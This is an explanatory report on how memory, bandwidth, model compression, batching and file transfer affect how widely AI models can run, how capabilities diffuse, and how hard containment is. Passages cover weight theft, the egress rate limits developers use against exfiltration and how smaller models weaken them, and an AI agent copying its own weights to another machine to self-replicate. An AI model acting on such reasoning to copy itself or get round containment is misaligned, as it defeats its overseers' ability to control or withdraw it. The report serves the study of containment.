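# How better hardware and networked distribution of AI models affect their spread and containment

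## What decides where an AI model can run and how easily it can be moved?

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and coding assistants, is stored as a file of billions of numbers. Any computer with enough memory and the right software can run the model. As chips improve and software uses them more efficiently, one machine can run a model that used to need several, or run many copies where it used to run one. People can also use networks to send the file to another machine or to split a single model across machines in different places.

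Forecasters make two claims based on these trends. The first is that running more copies of a capable model on the same hardware would allow more work on AI research, and so speed up progress. The second is that containment is harder if a model fits on cheap machines and is easy to move, because there are fewer places where anyone could stop it. Containment means being able to keep a model or an ability within chosen machines and users, or to withdraw it from them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, give both claims some support but settle neither. They think it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or "accelerate dramatically", the last if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They also report that many AI projects now depend less on large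 central installations, partly because of methods for training and running models across several sites.

Judging either claim takes some arithmetic about file sizes, memory and network links. Most of it is simple enough to do on paper.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the whole collection is usually called "the weights". People give a model's size in billions of parameters, so a "27B" model has 27 billion. The network reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

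Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next token, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats over an enormous body of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

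Inference means running the finished model to produce output. It doesn't change the weights, so a copy of the weights file works exactly as well as the original. Weights cost a great deal to make but almost nothing to copy. The limits on their spread are any secrecy around the file and the hardware a new holder needs to run it.

### Why memory matters more than raw computing speed

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and have their own fast memory. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, an analysis from Google, Ma and Patterson (2026) state that memory capacity sets the minimum hardware that can hold a model. If the weights do not fit in one chip's memory, the operator needs several chips, however fast each one is.

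Memory also limits speed. When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens together, so each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens at once. The model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the work of writing at about two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, so few that most of a data-centre chip's arithmetic units sit idle. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing as when reading the prompt.

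When a model serves one user, the number of tokens it generates per second cannot exceed the memory bandwidth (the bytes the memory can deliver per second) divided by the bytes it must read for each token.

A 27B model with 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter occupies 13.5 GB. Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for the capacity and speed of several kinds of memory. A 64 GB module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in a desktop computer or server, has plenty of room for the model but delivers only 51 GB per second, so the model could generate fewer than four tokens a second. A 48 GB stack of HBM4, the expensive memory on new data-centre chips, delivers 1,638 GB per second, enough for about 120 tokens a second. A 4,096 GB flash storage card could hold a model of one trillion parameters at 8 bits each (1 TB), but it reads at only 4 GB per second, so each token would take over four minutes if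 it needed the whole file.

So whether a machine "can run" a model usually depends on the minimum speed that is useful for the job. The figures above are for a single user. Operators who serve many requests from one loaded copy, a practice called batching, get far more total output from each fetch.

Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that one measure of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Anyone who extrapolates from the arithmetic speed of new chips will overestimate how much faster a single copy of a model can generate text.

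A model that spans several chips is also limited by communication between them, because they have to exchange partial results for every token. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the maximum possible speed of generation, counts this synchronisation as a basic constraint alongside bandwidth, capacity and arithmetic. The messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than how much data the link can carry. Delays are short between chips in the same rack but much longer between machines on opposite sides of a continent, and increasing the link's capacity does not remove the delay caused by distance.

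### Two ways to fit a bigger model on a smaller machine

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common format for trained models, and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The model loses some quality, and loses more as the number of bits falls. The smaller version usually generates text faster because the chip has fewer bytes to fetch.

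Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has calculated how large a model fits on a single gaming card. The card's memory must hold the weights, some software overhead, and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. In practice, a 4-bit model needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, a little over the theoretical half byte. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, sold as a 24 GB card, a 27B model takes 13.6 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). The cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens takes another 6.6 GiB and the overhead takes 2 GiB, which together with the weights almost exactly fills the card. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold a model with about 40B parameters.

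Epoch AI notes that models which reason at length can average 20,000 tokens of output, and that the cache would then grow to 15 GiB. The older card would have room for a model of only about 11B parameters, unless the operator used one of the available techniques for shrinking the cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that with long texts the cache can rival or exceed the weights in size, and that the chip has to reread it for every token. The long, many-step tasks that people want AI systems to do unattended need considerably more memory than a short chat with the same model.

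The other technique, mixture-of-experts, changes the model's design by dividing much of each layer into separate blocks called "experts". A small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, which has 47B parameters and uses 13B for any one token. It therefore needs as much memory as a 47B model, though only as much computation as a 13B one. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

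Recent designs push this much further. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75B parameters, of which about 3.3B are active per token. At 4 bits it would still occupy about 16 GB, but each token would need only about 1.7 GB of weights. On the ordinary DDR5 module from the earlier example, its ceiling would be about thirty tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, compared with about three for a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

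Mixture-of-experts designs therefore make models easier to run on machines with a lot of slow memory, but they don't help on machines with too little memory to hold the model. For frontier models (the most capable at a given date), too little memory is the main obstacle. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* finds that a frontier mixture-of-experts model needs several GPUs just to fit in memory, even for one user, and that consumer devices with unusually large memories still cannot hold one.

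### How long a move takes

Moving a model means sending its file, which takes the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The 27B model at 4 bits is 13.5 GB, or 108 billion bits, and a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second (Mbps) would send it in half an hour. The trillion-parameter model at 8 bits is 8 trillion bits and would take about 37 hours on the same connection. Data centres often have links of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more, which would send the larger file in about 13 minutes or less.

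| Model | File size | At 60 Mbps | At 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, 4 bits per parameter | 13.5 GB | 30 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 2 hours | 43 seconds |
| 1 trillion, 4 bits | 500 GB | 18.5 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1 TB | 37 hours | 13 minutes |

These times assume that the link runs at full speed throughout. Real transfers are slower, but they would have to be slower by a very large factor to matter much, because a day and a half is a short wait for a copy of something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

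Small and very large models are both easy to move, but only small ones are easy to find hardware for. One terabyte of weights would fill more than thirty RTX 5090 cards, not counting the memory needed for the cache, and someone would have to connect those cards well enough to work as one machine.

### Publication, theft and copying by an agent

Models most commonly reach new machines when their developers publish the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone can download these open-weight models and that the advanced ones tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards. The developer can take the original file off its website but has no control over the copies people have already downloaded.

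Developers of closed models worry about their weights being stolen. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tightened its security when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, on the grounds that stolen weights could let people use its models without the company's safeguards. One of its more than 100 security controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying out such large files would take a long time and show up as unusual traffic. At a hypothetical limit of 1 Mbps, a terabyte would take about three months and the 13.5 GB file would take thirty hours. The limit protects the largest models best, and it weakens as developers learn to fit the same ability into fewer bytes.

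In the remaining route, an AI agent does the copying instead of a human. An agent is a model with a harness, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent that can operate a computer can in principle copy its own weights and the program that runs them, then start that program on another machine. If the new copy works and can do the same, this is self-replication. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments. However skilled the agent is, the new machine still needs enough memory to run the model, and the weights still have to be transferred to it.

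### A capability can spread while the model stays where it is

All three routes involve moving a particular model. A capability can also spread without anyone transferring a file, because other people can train their own models to do the same things. This is usually called diffusion, a term that covers any spread of an ability to more people, organisations and machines.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares stealing a frontier model's weights with stealing a training technique. A thief who has the weights can use them immediately, with no further research, if they have the necessary hardware, which is a substantial requirement for a trillion-parameter model. A training technique gives the thief no model to run, but it can improve every later model they build if they also have the chips,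 data and engineers to use it.

Techniques are also much harder to secure than weights, which are somewhat protected by their size. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as compact as the one behind the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing traffic would not prevent such a leak.

Distillation falls between the two. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and the student gains part of the teacher's ability. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and that the method can spread advanced abilities even from closed models, since it needs only the teacher's answers. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it helps developers who are behind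 catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

Containing a particular model requires a different remedy from containing an ability. If a dangerous model has got loose, finding and deleting every copy would solve the problem unless someone recreates it. But deleting one model does little to contain an ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, once several other developers have trained models with the same skill. Control over hardware can affect both the running of moved copies and the training of new models. Running a copy requires only enough memory, while training a model from scratch requires far more hardware, although each published technique and available teacher model reduces the computing power a developer needs.

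## How quickly is the hardware needed for a given level of ability getting cheaper?

The cost of hardware for a given level of AI ability is falling because chips offer more computing and memory per dollar, developers find better methods of training and running models, and they train small models to match larger ones. Hardware improves by roughly 30% a year. Better methods, including those that make small models stronger, seem to cut running costs to about a third each year, although estimates vary widely.

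### Splitting the fall in price into its causes

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure these causes separately. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it used. They then kept only the models that offered the best score for the money at the time, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025.

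On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 26). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, the estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it rests on only 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the price rose.

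Some of the fall in price comes from companies cutting their profit margins rather than from better technology. Any hosting company can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep those prices close to the cost of the hardware. For open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2 for better methods. They estimate the effect of competition from the gap between 4.6 and 5.3, a factor of 1.15. On AIME, they estimate a factor of about 3.3 for better methods and 2.5 for competition.

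The 90% intervals for better methods run from about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 8 on AIME. The fall in price is also concentrated in the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, the price of a GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval included the possibility of no fall.

The hardware figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Rahman of Epoch AI. According to its title, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which is slightly faster. Correcting for that would raise their figure for better methods from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the intervals. A bigger problem is that memory capacity has improved more slowly. The memory on Nvidia's top gaming card grew by a third in a little over two years, from 24 GB in 2022 to 32 GB in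 2025.

The 3.2 figure already includes smaller models trained to match larger ones, so multiplying it by a separate rate for them would count them twice. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk on running AI on privately owned machines, relies on a separate estimate of how fast models shrink, called the "densing law". Across 51 open models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, researchers found that the best ability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, a model of equal ability needs about one-eleventh as many parameters after a year.

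That is much faster than the threefold fall in running costs, but both can be true. The densing law is about the number of parameters, whereas Gundlach and colleagues priced complete test runs, including the long reasoning that recent models write before they answer. A small model that reasons at length saves more memory than computation. The memory saving matters more for containment, because memory determines the minimum hardware needed to run a model.

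### Cheaper tokens, but not always cheaper tasks

People often cite the falling price of tokens as evidence that AI is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of token prices adjusted for model ability, much as statisticians adjust computer prices for speed. The adjusted price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

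Models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year. Almost all the rest of the fall came from new models that cost about as much as the weaker ones they surpassed. It came in jumps, with half of it in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the margin of error for those months allows for a moderate fall.

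A 40% fall is a drop by a factor of 1.7, far less than the factor of five to ten that Gundlach and colleagues report. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues followed only the best-value models. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price still fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

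The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model needs. Zhu tried to build an index of this price too, but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. One version of the index rose, another fell, and every interval for the rate of change included zero. This is mainly because the token counts come from a single round of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. In the revised paper, Zhu withdraws a result on task prices that appeared in the first version.

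In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman reached this figure by finding the cheapest way to get a given performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the record prices in Epoch AI's study, so the two results do not conflict. The evidence for a rapid fall in the price of a task therefore comes from studies that pick the cheapest option at each date. This is reasonable for judging what a determined user could do, but it overstates how much a typical customer saves.

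The newest abilities have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that this price can rise even as each unit of work gets cheaper. If each unit becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times more work, the best score costs 10 times more. Epoch AI found that the average length of a reasoning model's output was growing fivefold a year.

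Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that harder tasks often need more steps however well a developer has trained the model, which adds to the cost of running it. Using a model for these tasks can still be cheap compared with human labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that as tasks get longer, models succeed less often, but their successes are more likely to cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge.

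AI prices seem to fall fastest for the most advanced abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. A new ability may need expensive machines at first and become affordable soon afterwards, while the price of an old one has little further to fall.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3x to 60x

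Estimates of training efficiency are even less settled. Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability. The computing power needed for training affects how many organisations can build such a model, whereas the size of the finished model affects how many machines can run it.

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects the main estimates of how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. The best known, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. It covers only pre-training, the main stage of training. Later estimates include some gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gives 6x, 10x or 20x a year, depending on the method. The guess in the essay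 itself is about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

Researchers also mean different things by progress. Some ask how far improved methods can take a leading laboratory with a fixed amount of computing, while others ask how little computing a later developer needs to match an existing model. Matching is easier because the later developer knows that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model. It kept 97% of the original model's ability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much computing, not counting the computing used to train the original.

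The highest estimates measure this kind of catching up. Researchers pick a level of ability, find models that reached it using less and less computation for training, and draw a line through them. Because there are only a few models at each level, one unusual pair can make the line absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth as much computation to train. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

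One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found yearly rates of improvement from about 2x to 30,000x, depending on the level of ability. The median was 16x, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was almost 60x.

Critics objected that the result depended on inefficient reference models. Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used a great deal of computing for the ability they reached, so almost any efficient successor looks like a large improvement. Excluding both models lowers the average from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x, so they did raise the average but explain only part of why it is so high. The analysis also leaves out the extra computing that reasoning models use when they answer, and newer models may be better prepared for the tests. The median of 16x is the safer figure, but even that is probably high for work outside the tests.

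Estimates of rapid efficiency gains are hard to reconcile with how little the design of models has changed. In an essay, Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some methods only help at large scale.

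In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older network design in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates across roughly five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, developers who can afford only small training runs get much smaller gains from published methods than the headline rates, although they can still download a small model that a richer developer has trained.

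### What a single gaming card can run

Epoch AI has measured the combined effect of these trends by comparing the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models overall. It used the memory calculation from the previous section to limit the card-sized models to 28B parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, then to 40B for the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

Epoch AI searched public rankings for the strongest open-weight models under those limits. It used scores from independent testers when they were available and developers' own scores otherwise. It then fitted separate lines to the record scores of the small models and the frontier models, and measured the average gap in time between the lines.

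| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

Models that run on a graphics card a hobbyist can buy have matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32B parameters, scored 74% in July 2025. This lag fits with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by 5 to 22 months.

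The four measures overlap, since the combined index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. In its data, for example, Microsoft's 14B-parameter Phi-3 Medium beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond by 33% to 31%. But it was 74 points behind on LM Arena, which means users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time.

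Six of the nine tests that Zhu could check showed signs that models may have been trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments it cut the estimated fall in prices from more than 50% a year to about 30%. A small model can be ranked correctly even when the measured gap between it and a frontier model is wrong.

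Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. The study assumes texts of about 8,000 tokens and relies mostly on questions and short exchanges, so it gives little idea of the lag on long agent tasks. The newer evidence on agents is informal. Osman reports that the first local models he found useful in coding harnesses were GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5 Air, which needed at least four older gaming cards or one professional card. He says better models now run on a single gaming card, but he does not give test results, text lengths or success rates. The lag is likely to be larger on long tasks than on short ones, because the key-value cache takes up more of the card's memory.

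### From 500 GB to 32 GB

A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB, so the weights alone would fill sixteen RTX 5090 cards. To run on a single card, an equally capable model could have only about 40B parameters, 25 times fewer. If it has to write 20,000 tokens at a time, the cache would take up enough memory, by Epoch AI's estimate, to limit the model to about 25B parameters, 40 times fewer than the original.

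Better hardware will not close this gap soon. If the memory of gaming cards keeps growing at its recent pace, a 500 GB card is more than twenty years away, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from smaller models.

In mid-2026, Osman predicted that in about 18 months a 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744B parameters, of which 40B are active for each token. Running it today takes a high-end workstation or a server with eight professional cards. Osman's company helps customers run AI on their own hardware, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his forecast is specific enough to check.

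The table below shows how long the reduction would take at three rates. The first is the rate given by the densing law. The second comes from Osman's claim that Alibaba's recent 27B models surpass Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about 21 months earlier. This is a 15-fold reduction in size, or a halving every 5.4 months. The third assumes that size falls only as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce running costs.

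| Rate of shrinking | 1 trillion to 40B | GLM-5.2 to 40B | GLM-5.2 to 25B, for long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 3.5 months | 16 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| Half every 5.4 months | 25 months | 23 months | 26 months |
| 3x a year | 35 months | 32 months | 37 months |

Osman calls his forecast conservative, but it holds at only one of the three rates, that of the densing law, with three months to spare for short texts and one month for long ones. The lag Epoch AI found suggests a faster result. If models that run on a single card still trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, one of them should match GLM-5.2 within a year, because GLM-5.2 was probably behind the frontier itself.

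GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which also makes the task easier than the table suggests. Epoch AI notes that a mixture-of-experts model performs worse than a conventional model with the same total number of parameters. A conventional model could therefore match GLM-5.2 with fewer than 744B parameters, even without better training. It would need less memory but more computation relative to its size.

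Osman compares two Alibaba models: Qwen3.5, which has 397B parameters with 17B active, and Qwen3.6, a conventional 27B model released two or three months later. Qwen3.6 has about one-fifteenth as many parameters and does better on some coding tests, but Qwen3.5 still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts, so its developer may have to choose which abilities to keep.

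Eighteen months is therefore a reasonable forecast for how long the small model will take to match GLM-5.2's scores on coding and other common tests. The forecast looks optimistic if the small model has to match GLM-5.2's breadth of knowledge or do the same long agent tasks.

### What could slow the trend

Memory is the hardware component most likely to slow the fall in costs. The chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the largest makers of memory chips, expects the current shortage to last through 2030. Gundlach and colleagues' hardware rate comes from a 2024 estimate, so it may be too optimistic for the next few years. Osman says that RTX 3090 cards, which use a 2020 chip design, now sell for more than their original list price. If so, buyers get less memory per dollar than when the card was new.

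A shortage would raise the price of new machines without affecting the ones people already own. A smaller model can run on an old card as soon as its developer publishes it, so the shortage would slow the spread of large models much more than that of small ones. It would give developers another reason to make their models smaller.

The trend in small models depends on a few developers continuing to train them and publish the weights. Distillation needs a stronger model as the teacher, and the price of running the strongest models has been rising. If leading companies restricted access to their models, or open-weight developers stopped publishing, there would be fewer models to run on gaming cards even if the methods kept improving. Osman thinks the supply of open models will last only if businesses that now pay for cloud services help to fund it.

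## How many copies of a model can run on shared machines?

A 27B model that just fits on a gaming card leaves room for one conversation at a time. A data-centre chip has more memory and can run dozens of copies of the same model from a single set of weights. A "copy" here is one conversation or working agent, with its own text and key-value cache. People who forecast millions of copies of a future AI mean millions of these running at once, which would take far fewer than a million sets of weights.

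### How batching works

Suppose 50 people send requests to one chip. The server loads the model's weights into memory once and sets aside a separate cache for each conversation. To write the next token, the chip fetches the first layer's weights and applies them to the latest token in each of the 50 conversations. It then does the same with the second layer, and so on to the last. After this pass, every conversation has one more token. When a conversation finishes, the server clears that conversation's cache and gives the space to the next request in the queue.

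The Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB per second of memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A 27B model at 8 bits per weight needs 27 GB. The chip can read those weights about 124 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 124 tokens a second. The remaining 53 GB can hold about 50 conversations if each needs 1 GB of cache.

With 50 users, the chip still reads the weights only once per pass, but it also has to read every conversation's cache. While the conversations are short, the caches add little to read, and each user gets nearly 124 tokens a second. Once every cache has grown to 1 GB, the chip reads 77 GB per pass, which takes almost three times as long. Each user then gets about 43 tokens a second, but the chip produces about 2,200 in total, more than 17 times as many as it could for one user.

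The size of the cache therefore determines the number of copies, and cache size varies a great deal between designs. In its calculation for gaming cards, Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB of cache for a 27B model handling 8,000 tokens. At that size, the H100 would have room for only seven conversations. Some newer models compress the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but needs only 0.28 GB for the same length of text. If a developer adopts a more compact cache, operators can run many more copies on the chips they already own.

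### Hundreds of users on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together have 13.4 TB of memory. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. To write those 1,000 tokens, the rack reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes about 869 milliseconds however many users it serves. Each user adds 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

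The rack can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, because it can start on the next group's prompts while it writes the current group's answers. The time to serve a group of B users is then whichever of the two takes longer:

time in milliseconds = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

The two sides are equal at about 870 users. With fewer users, memory is the limit, and adding users increases the rack's total output. With more users, the arithmetic units are always busy, so total output stops rising and every extra user slows the others. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users, because the model must relate each token to all the earlier ones and this work grows with the square of the text's length.

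Real machines fall well short of this ideal. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs and got the best fit by assuming that chips achieve 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These assumptions lowered its estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Both estimates assume speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Without it, total output would be roughly half to two-thirds as high.

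Agents need larger caches than chat users, so fewer of them fit on one system. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replayed recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 turns to find out how many agents a system can support. According to its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), requests averaged about 27,000 input tokens and reached 131,000. The test doubles the number of agents until they become too slow, then narrows down the largest number that still meets the target speed. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets range from 20 to 180 tokens a second for each agent. The maximum number of copies therefore depends on the speed required, and an operator can fit in more by letting each one run more slowly, until memory runs out.

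Most of the text an agent processes is text it has processed before. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that stored context makes up more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Reusing a stored cache avoids most of the computation, but the cache has to stay somewhere in memory between requests.

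Batching gives large installations an advantage that cheaper chips do not remove. A model running at home for one user must read all its weights for every token, while a busy data centre shares each read among hundreds of users. Batching also makes many copies depend on the same machine, so an operator who switches off one rack stops every copy on it.

### The argument that copies could arrive all at once

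The idea that many copies could appear suddenly is older than large language models. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff argued that computers as powerful as a human brain would soon be cheap, that software with human-level ability would follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if the software took longer to develop than the hardware.

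If researchers found the software for advanced AI early, when only the biggest computers could run it, they could afford only a few copies, and those would be slow. If they found it decades later, it could run on cheap machines that already existed in large numbers. Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that an early transition to advanced AI would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

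Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time the software is ready, there may be enough hardware to run AIs that think far faster than humans, and that anyone can copy software. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) called this surplus hardware a "computing overhang". Nick Bostrom called it a "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gave it as one reason the transition to superintelligence could be fast.

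The argument depends on a large stock of suitable machines that are idle or easy to divert, and on the missing software arriving in one step. If the software arrives as a series of small improvements, people will put the hardware to use along the way. The argument does not depend on chips improving forever, and Muehlhauser and Salamon say they do not assume that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, will continue.

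That seems closer to what has happened. Steady improvements to language models have given developers a reason to buy chips for years, and developers use the chips as soon as they arrive. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that an overhang existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown 1,000-fold. But the overhang in 2022 was mostly in the capacity to make chips, which took years to turn into data centres.

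By 2026 the concern was a shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. The estimates are uncertain enough that supply may still have exceeded demand at the end of 2025, at least for short requests, but they don't suggest a large stock of idle machines.

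### What a training cluster could run

Even without idle machines elsewhere, a developer who has just trained a model can run copies of it on the cluster that trained it. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, opens by quoting two estimates of how many copies such a cluster could run. In one, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it", each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. According to the other, the chips used to train GPT-4 could run something like 300,000 copies of it, each writing 10 words a second.

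A basic estimate of how many copies a cluster can run is its computing speed divided by the speed each copy needs. A cluster of about 300,000 H100s can perform 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs 10^14 FLOP per second, so the cluster could run 3 million copies.

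This assumes that the arithmetic units never wait for memory. To estimate how bandwidth affects the total, we can divide the cluster into 3,000 groups of 100 chips, with each group holding one set of weights at 4 bits per parameter (500 GB). We also assume that every copy is working with 128,000 tokens of text and that its cache is as compact as Kimi K2.6's, about 4.5 GB. This assumption about the cache is generous, because a model that uses so many parameters per token would probably need a larger one.

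A group can read 335 TB per second at full speed, or about 100 TB per second at the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI found. Reading the weights 50 times a second uses 25 TB per second, which leaves 75 TB per second for the caches. Each copy has to read its 4.5 GB cache 50 times a second, or 225 GB per second, so a group can support about 330 copies and the whole cluster about 1 million. If each copy had a million tokens of text to work with, the total would fall to about 130,000.

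Operators can recover part of the loss through speculative decoding, which gets several tokens from each pass. They lose some of that gain when agents read new material, which takes arithmetic, and when requests arrive unevenly and leave some groups idle. A fair estimate for the example is several hundred thousand to a few million copies, which is fewer than the simple division gives. The rejoinder still holds, because even the low end is a very large workforce for one company to be able to start at short notice.

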